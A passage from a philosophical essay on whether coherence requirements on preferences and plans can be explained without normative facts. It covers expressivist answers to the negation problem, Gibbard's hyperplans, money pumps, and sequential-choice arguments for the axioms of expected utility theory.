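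He also denies that an agent can become coherent without giving anything up, though advocates of money pumps talk as if it could. An agent that pays a dollar to go round the circle can avoid the payment only by acting against one of its preferences. If it keeps A, it passes up C, which it prefers. If it stops at C, it passes up B, and if it stops at B, it passes up A. It may care more about satisfying each of these preferences than about a dollar. That is hard to take seriously for the coffee drinker's preferences about lumps of sugar, but easy for the preferences about populations, because each of those reflects something that people care about deeply.

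Carlsmith thinks it is circular to reply that the agent would get more of what it wants if it became coherent. This reply assumes that the agent already has a single consistent measure of what it wants, and an agent with such a measure would not need persuading to become coherent. Williams's recommendations have the same limitation, because they too start from what the agent wants.

Carlsmith saves his positive answer for a second essay, but the first gives some idea of it. He is wary of treating a person as a crowd of small agents who would all gain by cooperating. This can be useful, but the parts of a person may not have the orderly goals that bargaining requires. It can also let her "pass the buck" by asking something else what to do when she could answer for herself. This emphasis on answering for oneself resembles Bratman's idea that coherent plans are part of governing oneself, but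 Bratman also holds that people have a reason to govern themselves, which an error theorist cannot claim. The error theorist can still say that someone with cyclic preferences about three populations has to choose when all three are available, and that her current preferences do not determine which one.

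## Does the plan account explain inconsistency or assume it?

An error theorist can easily explain why "cyclic preferences are irrational" and "cyclic preferences are not irrational" are inconsistent. On her view, both sentences express beliefs, and they cannot both be true. An expressivist, who thinks the sentences express plans or similar attitudes, has to find the conflict in the attitudes themselves. Gibbard's model of worlds and hyperplans reliably identifies such conflicts, but critics argue that it does so only because Gibbard assumed them when he built it.

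### The missing place for "not"

Nicholas Unwin pointed out in 1999 that expressivists have trouble with the word "not". Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, explains the problem using disapproval of murder as the example, but it also arises for plans. Suppose Mia is going out and can either take her umbrella or leave it at home.

| What Mia thinks | What Mia plans |
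|---|---|
| She thinks she ought to take the umbrella | She plans to take it |
| She does not think she ought to take it | She does not plan to take it |
| She thinks it is not the case that she ought to take it | ? |
| She thinks she ought not to take it | She plans not to take it |

The sentences on the left mean different things. If Mia has never thought about the umbrella, she does not think she ought to take it, but she has no view about whether taking it is optional. If she thinks it is not the case that she ought to take it (that she need not take it), she has a view, but she may still think taking it would be fine. If she thinks she ought not to take it, she has ruled that out. "Thinks she ought to take it" has three places for a "not", because we can deny the thinking, the "ought" or the taking, while "plans to take it" has only two.

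We can adapt an argument Schroeder makes about disapproval to show that Mia's thought that she need not take the umbrella could not be a plan to do something else. Suppose it were a plan to do X. That plan has to conflict with planning to take the umbrella, so X must be incompatible with taking it. By the same reasoning, thinking that she need not leave the umbrella would be a plan to do some Y that is incompatible with leaving it. Then doing X would mean leaving the umbrella and doing Y would mean taking it, so the two plans would conflict. But Mia can consistently think both that she need not take the umbrella and that she need not leave it, because that is just to think that taking it is optional.

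The obvious remedy is to say that Mia *permits* herself to leave the umbrella, and that permitting is a different attitude from planning, but the expressivist then has to explain why permitting herself to leave it conflicts with planning to take it. Schroeder compares this expressivist to a woman who thinks permissibility and impermissibility are two separate properties and cannot define either in terms of the other. She says that nothing can have both, and that by "not permissible" she means "impermissible". Her view gives the right answers but does not explain why nothing can have both properties.

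The problem gets worse with more complex sentences. Thinking that stealing is wrong and lying is wrong is different from thinking that it is wrong to steal and lie together, so the first thought isn't just disapproval of a combined act. It seems to require its own attitude, and its negation another. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept this consequence and posit a new kind of attitude for every logical form. Schroeder objects that they have listed what an expressivist needs to explain without explaining it.

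Schroeder makes a similar complaint about Gibbard. In the umbrella model, "I ought to take the umbrella" holds at 6 of the 18 pairs, and Gibbard represents its negation by the other 12. Schroeder objects that this describes the state of mind of accepting the negation as the one that disagrees with thinking one ought to take the umbrella, without explaining what that state is or why it disagrees.

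For Gibbard, permitting an option amounts to disagreeing with ruling it out, because a hyperplan either rejects an option or rejects rejecting it. Silk (2015), in *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist*, replies that someone may disagree with ruling an option out because she has decided to take no attitude towards it. For example, a guest may think it is none of her business whether her host takes an umbrella. She disagrees with forbidding him to leave it at home, but she isn't permitting him to leave it either.

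### Indifference and indecision

If Mia thinks the umbrella is optional, she is indifferent about it, which is different from being undecided. An expressivist has to explain the difference without saying that an indifferent person believes the options are equally good, because that looks like a belief in a normative fact. In *Negation for expressivists*, Dreier (2006) proposes to explain it with preferences. As Silk reports the definition, someone is indifferent between two options if she prefers neither to the other, prefers to both anything she prefers to one, and likes less than both anything she likes less than one. If she prefers neither option but they compare differently with some third option, she is undecided.

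Suppose someone prefers eleven jellybeans to ten, but has no preference between a doughnut and either number of jellybeans. On Dreier's definition, she is undecided between ten jellybeans and the doughnut, because she prefers eleven jellybeans to ten but not to the doughnut. This seems right. If she thought ten jellybeans and the doughnut were equally good, one more jellybean should have made her prefer the jellybeans.

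Silk describes a man called Chip for whom Dreier's definition of indifference gives the wrong answer. Chip would rather eat either vanilla or chocolate ice cream than be stabbed, and would rather win the lottery than eat either. He has never compared the two flavours. Both compare in the same way with everything else he has a view about, so the definition counts him as indifferent between them, although he is undecided. Dreier suggests that such cases would be rare if we also considered people's preferences among gambles. But offering Chip gambles involving ice cream might lead him to form the preference he had lacked. And whether he has made up his mind about two flavours should not depend on how many other things he has thought about.

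Silk also points out that people can be neither indifferent nor undecided. A parent who can save only one of two children may prefer neither option. She isn't indifferent if the offer of a free box of tissues for saving the older child would not settle the question. She may also have thought about it as much as she ever will and concluded that the two lives cannot be compared, in which case she isn't undecided either.

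### Two ways for attitudes to clash

Even if we could define indifference perfectly, Schroeder thinks that we would still need to explain why it conflicts with disapproval. He distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency between attitudes. In **A-type** inconsistency, someone has the same attitude towards two contents that cannot both be true, as when Mia believes that it is raining and also believes that it is not. He thinks intentions can be inconsistent in this way too, but some attitudes cannot, since Mia can wonder whether it is raining and also wonder whether it is not without being inconsistent. **B-type** inconsistency is between two different attitudes towards the same thing, such as disapproving of murder and tolerating it. Schroeder thinks that expressivists can fairly assume that some of their attitudes can be inconsistent in the A-type way, because belief and intention are familiar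 examples. But if they merely declare that disapproval and tolerance conflict, they are assuming what they set out to explain.

Schroeder looks for a solution by asking why "grass is not green" raises no such problem. Thinking that grass is green consists of a general attitude, belief, and a property, being green, so the "not" in "Jon thinks that grass is not green" can apply to the property. If the thought were a single attitude with no parts, the "not" would have nowhere to go, and we would have to invent a second attitude for thinking that something is not green. So he divides disapproval in the same way, into a general attitude, which he calls **being for**, and something that one is for. Thinking that stealing is wrong might then consist in being for blaming people for stealing, and thinking that it is *not* wrong would consist in being for *not* blaming them for it.

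We can do the same for Mia. If she thinks she ought to take the umbrella, she is for blaming herself if she leaves it. If she thinks she need not take it, she is for not blaming herself if she leaves it. If she thinks she ought not to take it, she is for blaming herself if she takes it. The "not" now falls in a different place in each of the last two cases. Thinking she ought to take the umbrella conflicts with thinking she need not, because she cannot both blame herself and not blame herself for leaving it.

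The proposal also applies to arguments. Suppose someone thinks that lying is wrong, and that if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong. Write α for blaming people for lying and β for blaming them for getting a little brother to lie. She is for α and for (not-α or β). If she denied that getting your little brother to lie is wrong, she would also be for not-β. Nobody can do all three, so anyone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion is for something impossible. Schroeder needs no new attitude for the "if", only ordinary logic applied to what the person is for.

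This solution is elegant, but it also changes the account of ordinary belief. People can say "it is raining and I ought to take the umbrella", which combines a description with a normative judgement. *On Leaving Room for Doubt* (Faraci 2017) explains that Schroeder can preserve the logic of such sentences only by treating ordinary beliefs as states of being for as well. Believing that grass is green becomes, roughly, being for proceeding as if grass is green. Expressivists began by contrasting belief with attitudes like desire and intention, so it would be surprising if they had to explain a belief about the colour of grass as one of those attitudes.

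Faraci also argues that the solution cannot represent a familiar sort of doubt. Someone who thinks that nothing is wrong presumably thinks that stealing is not wrong. On Schroeder's proposal, she is therefore for not blaming people for stealing, but she may have meant only that questions about how to treat thieves have no correct answers. The same problem arises for an error theorist who says that cyclic preferences are not irrational, since she does not mean to permit them. Some expressivists will not mind. Faraci cites R. M. Hare, who doubted that it makes sense to worry that nothing matters. But an expressivist who wants to argue with error theorists should at least be able to represent what they think.

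It is also unclear whether being for is the right sort of attitude. Schroeder describes it as a very general positive attitude that tends to lead to action. But we can have positive attitudes towards things that exclude one another, as Timna does when she wants both to study and to see a film. Schroeder needs A-type inconsistency, so being for must be more like intention than desire. He admits that intention would be a poor model if, as Gilbert Harman and others think, intentions conflict only because they involve beliefs. Expressivists who adopt his solution therefore need something like Bratman's defence of the view that plans have consistency norms of their own.

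### Preferences that form an order

Silk thinks expressivists can explain the conflict without appealing to the attitude of being for or to a brute clash between two attitudes. He starts from a standard account in linguistics of words like "must" and "may", on which we rank the relevant possibilities from better to worse by some standard, such as the law. "You must pay your taxes" is true if you pay them in *all* the highest-ranked possibilities, and "you may pay by cheque" is true if you do so in *some* of them. Silk then treats the ranking as a record of the speaker's preferences. The basic attitude in his account is conditional weak preference, which is roughly liking one alternative at least as much as another, given certain circumstances.

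If Mia thinks she must take the umbrella, she takes it in all of her most preferred alternatives. If she thinks she need not, she leaves it behind in at least one of them. No ranking can have both features, so anyone who accepts both claims has preferences that no single ranking represents. The account also handles Chip's case. Being indifferent between two options means liking each at least as much as the other. Chip likes neither vanilla nor chocolate at least as much as the other, so he isn't indifferent, whatever he thinks about the lottery.

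Silk's explanation assumes that preferences that do not form a ranking are incoherent. He leaves it to decision theorists to explain why, and points out that every account has to start from some assumption. Schroeder, for instance, still has to explain why it is incoherent to be for two things that exclude one another. That is a fair defence if we only want to understand the word "not", but the assumption makes Silk's account much less useful for explaining coherence requirements. For example, an expressivist cannot use it to explain what is wrong with the coffee drinker's cyclic preferences about sugar, because those preferences do not form a ranking and the account already assumes that such preferences are incoherent.

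### Conflicts where there should be none

Expressivists can also find too many inconsistencies. Mark van Roojen warned in *Expressivism and Irrationality* (1996) that attitudes can clash even when the sentences expressing them are consistent. Shiller discusses one such case, Moore's paradox, in *A Primitive Solution to the Negation Problem*. It would be irrational for Mia to believe both that it is raining and that she does not believe it is raining. But it could be raining without her believing it, so the two claims do not contradict each other. An expressivist who says that sentences are inconsistent whenever it is irrational to combine the attitudes they express gets this case wrong. Shiller notes that Mia can *suppose* both things at once without difficulty, which may help distinguish her clash from the kind that makes sentences inconsistent, but he admits that he has no full account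 of the difference.

Shea, in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can’t Pick up the Moral Slack*, raises a similar objection to the plan account in particular. Two plans conflict if no one could carry out both, but she argues that two "ought" judgements can be consistent even if no one could act on both.

In one example, Bob has promised to visit his lonely great-aunt in a nursing home, which allows her one visitor each weekend. Bob is selfish and has booked a luxury getaway instead. His sister Ann knows this, and we naturally think that Bob should visit but won't, so Ann should. On Alisabeth Ayars's account, however, to judge that someone should do something is to decide *that they do it*. If she is right, we are being incoherent, because we are deciding that Bob visit and that Ann visit while knowing that only one of them can. But Ann can sensibly visit in Bob's place while still thinking that he ought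 to be the one visiting.

Ayars might say that we think only that Ann should visit *if Bob does not*, a decision compatible with deciding that Bob visit. Shea replies that once we learn that Bob isn't going, we can drop the condition and conclude that Ann should visit, while still thinking that Bob should. It doesn't help to say that the judgements are about different circumstances. Given the same facts, up to the moment when Bob boards his flight, Ann should visit because Bob is not going to, and Bob should visit because he promised.

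Gibbard avoids this objection because he treats the judgements as plans for being two different people. We can plan to visit if we are Bob and to visit if we are Ann, and since nobody could be both, the plans do not conflict. So Gibbard's account is a better guide than Ayars's to when such judgements are compatible.

But the separation causes a problem elsewhere. Shea points out that we sometimes judge that two people *both* ought to do something, and mean more than that each of them ought to. John and Jim both ought to pass an exam, and it would be good if both did. By contrast, even if the nursing home allowed two visitors, it might be bad for Ann and Bob both to visit, because their aunt finds it overwhelming to follow more than one relative. Gibbard can express the judgement that each of them should visit by combining a plan for being Ann with a plan for being Bob. He has no obvious way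 to express the further judgement about the pair, because there is no such thing as being Ann and Bob at once. (He could perhaps plan for being a team, but John and Jim are not a team and are supposed to sit the exam separately.)

Shea's other case is a problem for both Gibbard and Ayars. Claire's uncle is in hospital. She could drive there and visit him, which would be best, or stay at home and call him. She cannot do both, because there is no mobile signal within 100 miles of the hospital. Claire always means to visit, but she hates hospitals, and whenever she drives there she goes for a massage at the spa next door instead. She could resist the spa, but she won't. It seems that Claire should drive there and visit, and also that she should stay at home and call, since she won't visit. No one can carry out both plans for being Claire, so the plan account implies that making both judgements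 is incoherent.

Whether that is the wrong result depends on a dispute in ethics. **Possibilists** think that people should do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to them. Claire could drive there and visit, so she should do that, and it is false that she should stay at home and call. **Actualists** compare what would happen if she did something with what would happen if she didn't. If Claire stayed at home and called, her uncle would at least hear from her, and if she didn't, she would end up at the spa and he would hear from nobody. Actualists therefore think she should stay at home and call. They also think she should drive there and visit, because things would go better if she did than if she didn't.

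The plan account treats the two judgements as incompatible, which is correct if the possibilists are right but mistaken if the actualists are. Many philosophers find possibilism implausible because it seems to ignore people's predictable failings. For example, a man who always loses his temper in faculty meetings should perhaps stay away from them, even though he could go and behave himself. Shea's argument does not depend on who is right, because expressivists generally hope to explain what normative judgements are without taking sides in ethics, and accepting the plan account means siding with the possibilists.

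Claire's weakness of will does not fully explain the incoherence. An expressivist could appeal to Stephen White's argument that someone who is already irrational can have "oughts" that commit her to incoherent intentions. But on the plan account, anyone who makes both judgements is incoherent. Claire's strong-willed cousin would be incoherent for thinking both that Claire should visit and that Claire should stay at home and call.

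A better reply is to make plans relative to a menu of options. In Gibbard's model, a hyperplan p takes a situation s and permits some of the options open in it. We could let it take a menu O as well, where O is some or all of those options:

p(s, O) ⊆ O, where p(s, O) always contains at least one option.

The cousin's plan for being Claire permits only visiting when the options are visiting, calling and going to the spa, and only calling when the options are calling and going to the spa. These plans are compatible, just as someone can plan to order the fish and also plan to order the soup if there is no fish. On this model, two plans conflict only if they select different options from the same set. Actualists and possibilists can both use the model, but they disagree about which sets of options are relevant to what Claire ought to do.

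Shea considers a reply of this kind and takes no position on whether expressivists should adopt it. She thinks they would still be choosing between actualism and possibilism when they decided what planning involves. That objection seems too harsh if the new model can represent both views. The problem is instead that when Claire stands in her kitchen wondering whether to get into the car, her two plans for different menus don't settle the question unless she also knows which menu to choose from. Expressivists were attracted to plans because plans settle what to do, and an actualist who makes both judgements has not yet settled it.

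### Does a norm have to forbid the conflict?

Suppose Mia plans to take the umbrella and also permits herself to leave it. If we say this is a defect because she *ought not* to combine the two attitudes, our explanation relies on an "ought." A realist will say that this "ought" refers to the kind of normative fact that expressivists wanted to avoid.

Shiller clarifies this charge by separating two things people may mean when they say that attitudes conflict. They may mean that people tend not to have both attitudes, and that they feel a strain when they do. This is a psychological claim that doesn't require a norm. They may also mean that people *should* not have both and are right to feel the strain. Only this second claim seems to reintroduce normative facts.

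Expressivists can treat the claim that Mia should not combine the attitudes as expressing a plan, like any other normative judgement. Shiller recommends that they apply their theory to every norm, including the norms of rationality. The claim about Mia then describes no fact, and people who make it are only planning not to combine such attitudes. Shiller argues that accepting a separate norm for each of the endless pairs of attitudes that can conflict does not count against a psychological theory, because a long list of norms does not make the world more complicated if norms are not part of the world.

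This keeps out normative facts, but a plan not to combine two attitudes cannot be what makes them inconsistent. If a millionaire offered Mia a fortune to have two inconsistent plans about her umbrella for a minute, she might well plan to have them. We might even agree that she should, but the plans would still be inconsistent. *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (Daskal 2009) discusses Gibbard's related distinction between what to do and what to plan to do. Xanthippe might plan to flee if she were Socrates in prison, and yet plan, for that same case, to *plan* to drink the hemlock, because Socrates would be right to trust his own best judgement. Daskal doubts that it makes sense to separate the two. But if Gibbard is right that it does, then a plan about which plans to have is distinct from those plans and does not determine whether they conflict.

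Bex-Priestley and Gamester (2023), in *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem*, propose another way to avoid normative facts. They defend hybrid expressivism, on which a moral judgement combines a belief with a desire-like attitude. They suggest that expressivists should explain what it is to *think* that two sentences are inconsistent, rather than what it is for them to be inconsistent. To think so is to think that the sentences cannot both be true. They argue that this thought is coherent and that nobody can rationally reject it. If they are right, expressivists are entitled to call Mia's judgements inconsistent. But asking what makes it irrational to reject the thought raises much the same question again.

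A different reply is that the conflict is a brute feature of the attitudes. Shiller gives this reply for the psychological part. He proposes that we make it part of the concepts of disapproval and tolerance that people tend not to have both towards the same thing, so two states that did not interfere with each other in this way would not be disapproval and tolerance. We already do something similar with belief, desire and intention, since a state with no tendency to combine with desires to produce intentions would not be a belief. He also suggests how people could have come to have so many conflicting attitudes. Evolution had already produced a mechanism for forming endless mutually exclusive beliefs, and could have adapted it to form normative judgements.

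Baker and Woods, in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency* (2015), argue that we are already familiar with clashes between different attitudes. Faraci reports that one of their examples is liking and disliking the same thing, but he doubts that this is similar enough to moral disagreement. If you love chocolate ice cream and your friend hates it, you don't seem to disagree in the way two people do when one thinks stealing is wrong and the other thinks it isn't. *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* (2021) defends a more basic clash, between assenting to something and dissenting from it. It argues that this clash explains at least as much as Schroeder's account does, since he too has to assume that it is inconsistent to hold some attitude toward inconsistent contents.

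That comparison is fair, and no one can explain everything. A brute tendency is not a normative fact, so this reply avoids the realist's conclusion. But the other half of the charge stands, because the reply assumes the conflict without explaining it. The reply also does little for the revisionary expressivist, because people might have no attitude that fits his definition.

The most promising reply is that the conflict follows from what the attitudes do. Bratman's account of planning already explains why a plan to take the umbrella conflicts with a plan to leave it: if Mia has both, neither settles what she will do. It is less obvious why planning to take it should conflict with *permitting* herself to leave it, since permission does not commit her to leaving it. But Bratman also says that plans filter out options. If Mia requires herself to take the umbrella, she removes leaving it from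 the options she will consider, whereas permitting herself to leave it keeps that option, so she cannot do both in the same deliberation.

This is an answer to Schroeder's complaint that permitting and requiring are unrelated attitudes that expressivists merely declare to conflict. They are two things that Mia can do with the same option, and we can explain without mentioning any norm why she cannot do both. Faraci similarly observes that pairs of attitudes in general seem to conflict when they lead people in opposite directions. It still doesn't follow that Mia *ought* to give up one of her attitudes. To say that she ought to, an expressivist can add that he plans not to deliberate in such a muddled way. His plan can be about the conflict without creating it, so the explanation is not circular. An error theorist who thinks that "ought" describes a normative fact will not accept this account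 of what the expressivist is saying, but she can accept the account of the conflict.

The reply works best for options that someone is actually considering. A plan for what to do if one were Brutus filters options only in imagination. The reply also doesn't obviously apply to cyclic preferences. Whenever the café offers the coffee drinker two of her three cups, she can rule one out. Each pair is a different menu, and she has settled what to choose from each.

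## How much of expected utility theory follows from consistent plans

The coffee drinker has decided what to choose from each pair of cups, yet her preferences violate one of the axioms of expected utility theory. So anyone who explains coherence in terms of plans has to say whether consistent planning requires all, some or none of the axioms.

The standard version of the theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, has four axioms about an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. **Completeness** requires that for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. **Transitivity** requires that if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z. **Independence** requires that her preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option at the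 same probability. If she prefers tea to coffee, she must also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. **Continuity** rules out stakes so high that no probability can offset them. If she prefers a free holiday to an ordinary week, and an ordinary week to death, there must be some chance of death small enough that she would accept it to get the holiday.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. She doesn't have to calculate these averages, only choose as if she did. But as the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT) points out in *There are no coherence theorems*, this theorem doesn't mention losing money or anything else that might go wrong for someone who breaks the axioms.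 The same is true of L. J. Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as her values from her preferences. Someone who thinks the axioms are requirements of coherence has to argue for them separately.

In his 2006 lectures, Gibbard assumes "without further argument" that the constraints of decision theory are constraints of consistency in action, or something close to it. He later says it is "highly contentious" whether they are requirements of coherence in any ordinary sense.

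Gibbard needs the assumption for an argument in ethics that he takes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose one set of social rules would give Ida a life worth 9 and Jay a life worth 1, and another would give Ida 5 and Jay 3. The numbers represent your own preferences about living each life, and you have an equal chance of being either person. The first set of rules gives you an average of 5 and the second an average of 4, so if your preferences satisfy the axioms, you prefer the first. Harsanyi proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and who has an equal chance of being anybody, would choose the rules that produce the greatest total. Someone who chooses the second set to protect whoever turns out to be Jay is therefore inconsistent if the axioms are requirements of consistency, but otherwise she may just disagree with Gibbard about what to do.

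### A cycle that can be carried out

Gibbard counts plans as incoherent if no complete contingency plan could contain them all. Suppose the coffee drinker plans to take one lump of sugar when offered one or two, two when offered two or three, and three when offered three or one. She can carry out all of these plans, just as someone with cyclic preferences about populations can act on each preference in turn. So requiring that plans can be carried out together does not alone rule out the cycle.

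A hyperplan also has to cover the occasion on which the café offers all three cups, and it must permit at least one of them. This causes trouble for her if we make two further assumptions. One is that she permits an option only if she prefers nothing else on the menu to it, which is close to Gibbard's own account of thinking an act okay. The other is that her preferences stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Writing O for the menu, we then have

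p(O) = the options x in O such that she prefers no other option in O to x.

When O contains all three cups, she cannot permit any of them, because she prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C. So no hyperplan fits her preferences.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption of fixed preferences, which planning does not obviously require. A guest who doesn't want to seem greedy might never take the largest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when offered small and medium, but the medium slice when a large one is also offered. She seems to prefer small to medium on the first menu and medium to small on the second, yet there is nothing wrong with her plan.

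A defender of fixed preferences can reply that the guest's options differ, because taking the medium slice is greedy only when it is the largest. But the coffee drinker could likewise say that having one lump when she might have had two is a different outcome from having one lump when she might have had three. If she can redescribe her options this freely, the requirement rules out nothing. The natural answer is that the guest cares about seeming greedy, whereas the coffee drinker cares only about how her coffee tastes. That seems right, and even an error theorist can accept it, since it is a claim about what the two women care about. But a coffee drinker who did care which cups she had turned down would not be inconsistent.

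Even with fixed preferences, the test excludes very little. For each pair of cups, someone can permit choosing only the first, only the second, or either, so three cups, which form three pairs, allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns of preference.

| What we require of the pattern | Patterns left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| No cycle | 25 |
| Anyone who prefers one cup to a second, and the second to a third, prefers the first to the third | 19 |
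| The cups form a ranking from best to worst, with ties allowed | 13 |

The requirements of joint realisability and fixed preferences rule out only two of the 27 possible patterns of preference among three options. For example, they permit someone to prefer A to B and B to C while having no preference between A and C. She can take A when all three are available. Completeness and transitivity together leave only 13 patterns. Omohundro tried in 2007 to derive expected utility theory from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities, and EJT accuses him of mistaking the absence of cycles for transitivity.

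In another way, the test seems too strict. *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (Goldstein 2016) describes Susan, who has planned a separate visit to each of 20 cathedrals in Europe but can afford only 19 tickets. She is quite sure that a strike or a special event will keep her out of one of them, so she keeps all 20 plans and also plans to skip at least one cathedral. No complete plan could contain all of these, yet Susan seems sensible. Bratman could reply, as he did about the video game player, that Susan is only trying to visit each cathedral, but Goldstein finds this less plausible as the number of plans grows. A better reply is that Susan has a single conditional plan, to visit each cathedral if it is open and she still has the money. She could carry out that plan whatever happens. But then the test applies to the plan she would describe if pressed, not to the 20 visits in her diary.

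### Paying to remove a bullet

Gibbard tests the axioms on a puzzle by Richard Zeckhauser. You have to play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, but you can pay to remove it. What is the most you would pay? Now suppose the revolver holds four bullets, and you can pay to remove just one. Would you pay more or less than before?

Most people answer that they would pay less. Expected utility theory implies that they should pay more. Let death be worth 0, survival with all your money 1, and survival after paying x be worth v(x), which falls as x rises. With one bullet, you have a 5/6 chance of surviving if you keep your money, and you are certain to survive if you pay. So the most you would pay is the x for which

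v(x) = 5/6.

With four bullets, you have a 1/3 chance of surviving if you keep your money and a 1/2 chance if you pay. The most you would pay is the y for which

1/2 × v(y) = 1/3, so v(y) = 2/3.

Since 2/3 is less than 5/6, y is more than x. For example, if v falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the payment rises from nothing to £600,000, x is £100,000 and y is £200,000. Paying raises your chance of survival by 1/6 in both games, but in the four-bullet game you have a good chance of dying anyway, and the money is worth nothing to you if you die.

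This calculation treats death as equally bad whether or not you have paid. A parent may disagree, since paying leaves less for their children to inherit. Suppose that dying after paying y is worth −h(y). Then the most you would pay is the y that satisfies v(y) = 2/3 + h(y), and this is less than x if h(y) is greater than 1/6. So a parent who would pay less in the four-bullet game may still be obeying the axioms. Gibbard thinks the main things that matter in these choices are your chance of surviving and how poor you will be if you do, and the rest of the argument assumes this.

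He argues for the surprising answer with a two-stage game. In the first stage, you play with three bullets and cannot pay to get out. If you survive, you play again with two bullets, but now you can pay to remove both.

| Game | Chance of survival if you don't pay | Chance of survival if you pay |
|---|---|---|
| One bullet, pay to remove it | 5/6 | 1 |
| Four bullets, pay to remove one | 1/3 | 1/2 |
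| Three bullets, then two, pay to remove both | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |
| Two bullets, pay to remove both | 2/3 | 1 |

The two-stage game offers the same chances as the four-bullet game, so presumably you should be willing to pay the same in each. Once you have survived the first stage, you face a revolver with two bullets, and you would surely pay more to remove two bullets than to remove one. So you should pay more in the four-bullet game than in the one-bullet game.

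This argument assumes three things. First, you treat equal chances alike, whether you face them in one stage or two. Second, the amount you plan at the start to pay if you survive is the amount you would choose to pay once you have survived. Third, your choices are separable, meaning that after the first stage you ignore the risk you have already run and choose as if the game were just beginning.

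Nora gives the popular answers. She would pay up to £100,000 to remove the only bullet and up to £200,000 to remove both of two, but at most £50,000 to remove one of four. Suppose she is about to play the two-stage game and knows that if she survives the first stage, she can remove both remaining bullets for £150,000. At the start, a plan to pay would raise her chance of surviving the whole game from 1/3 to 1/2, which she thinks is worth no more than £50,000, so she plans to refuse. But if she survives the first stage and reconsiders, she will want to pay, because emptying the revolver is then worth £200,000 to her.

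Nora can lose money because of this. Before the game, someone offers, for £100, to make sure she never gets the chance to remove the bullets. If she expects to change her mind after the first stage, she will accept. Like the agent who pays a coin to keep what it already holds, she has then bought something she could have had for free, since refusing to pay later would have given her the same 1/3 chance of survival and left her £100 richer if she lived.

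### Hammond's argument

Gibbard thinks the clearest case for calling people like Nora incoherent comes from Peter Hammond, who works with sequences of decisions. He regrets that Hammond uses "fearsome mathematical apparatus", but the core of a sequential argument for independence is short. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y. With probability p she will get to choose between them, and otherwise she will get Z.

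1. If she gets to choose, she will choose X, because by separability she chooses as if the decision began there.
2. Her plan at the start matches what she would choose later, so she plans to choose X.
3. This plan gives her X with probability p and Z otherwise. The alternative was Y with probability p and Z otherwise.
4. She treats equal chances alike, so if someone offers her these two lotteries outright, she will choose the one with X in it.

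This condition is the independence axiom. In the two-stage game, Z is death in the first stage, p is 1/2, X is surviving for certain after paying, and Y is a 2/3 chance of surviving with all her money.

We can use the same assumptions against the coffee drinker without stipulating that her preferences stay fixed. Suppose she takes A when the café offers all three cups at once. Now suppose the café offers them in two steps, so that she can either take B immediately or go on to choose between A and C. To get A, she would have to choose it over C at the second step, but by separability she will choose C, because she prefers C to A. So she ends up with A when the café offers the cups together, but not when it offers the same cups in two steps. If she instead takes B from all three, the café can make the second step a choice between B and A, and if she takes C, a choice between C and B. Whichever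 cup she takes from the full menu, there is an order of offers in which she would not end up with it.

These steps do not yield continuity. Someone who always chooses whatever gives her the best chance of survival, and considers money only to break ties, violates continuity because she would not accept any chance of death, however small, for the sake of a holiday. In Zeckhauser's game, she would pay everything she has to remove a single bullet, however many bullets there were. But she has a complete plan, and she makes the same choices whether she plans them in advance or decides on the spot. Gustafsson offers a money pump for continuity, as he does for each of the axioms, but his arguments depend on completeness, which is disputed.

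Only one of the three assumptions in the argument for independence looks like a requirement that plans be consistent. If Nora plans to refuse the £150,000 offer and also plans to accept it if she survives, she has two plans for the same occasion and cannot carry out both. But she could treat equal chances differently in the two games without conflict, since she would be planning for different games. She could also reject separability without making her plans conflict.

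### Carrying out the plan because it was the plan

Edward McClennen, one of the critics of classical decision theory whom Gibbard cites, defends resolute choice. A resolute Nora decides at the start to refuse the offer, and if she survives the first stage, she refuses it because that was her plan. She doesn't need to pay anyone £100 to remove the temptation. If a different game began with two bullets, she would still pay up to £200,000 to remove them.

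Nora can put this into a single complete plan. A situation in Gibbard's formal model includes a whole possible world, with its past. Nora is therefore in a different situation when she has just survived a round with three bullets than when she has just sat down to play, even if the revolver and the price are the same. A hyperplan can permit paying in one situation and forbid it in the other. So Nora's plan is consistent on Gibbard's test, even though she breaks independence.

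Her choice is still hard to admire. She faces a revolver with two bullets in it and would gladly pay £150,000 to empty it if the game were starting now, but she refuses because of a danger that has passed. Gibbard thinks it clearly makes no difference whether you decide what to pay at the start or after surviving. Bratman's worry about rule worship seems to apply here too, because she would apparently do better by reconsidering.

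But *better* is ambiguous in Nora's case. At the start, knowing full well how she will feel later, she prefers the plan to refuse. After the first stage she prefers to pay. Separability favours the later preference, which she can reasonably question. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka that Goldstein discusses, a billionaire will give you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you don't have to drink it to get the money. Goldstein finds it intuitively irrational to intend to drink it. A resolute chooser could form the intention, collect the money and then drink because that was the plan, ending up ill but a million dollars richer. Someone who chooses afresh in the afternoon will not drink. If she foresees this, she may be unable to form the intention at midnight, and so will not get the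 money.

This is awkward for anyone who wants to derive expected utility theory from the nature of planning. On Bratman's account, plans settle questions in advance, but separability requires Nora to choose as if she had never made a plan. Someone whose later preferences agree with her plan can still carry it out, but when the two conflict, separability makes the plan irrelevant. The fact that plans settle questions in advance best explains why they should be consistent, and it gives some support to Nora's resolve but none to separability, the assumption that would make her incoherent.

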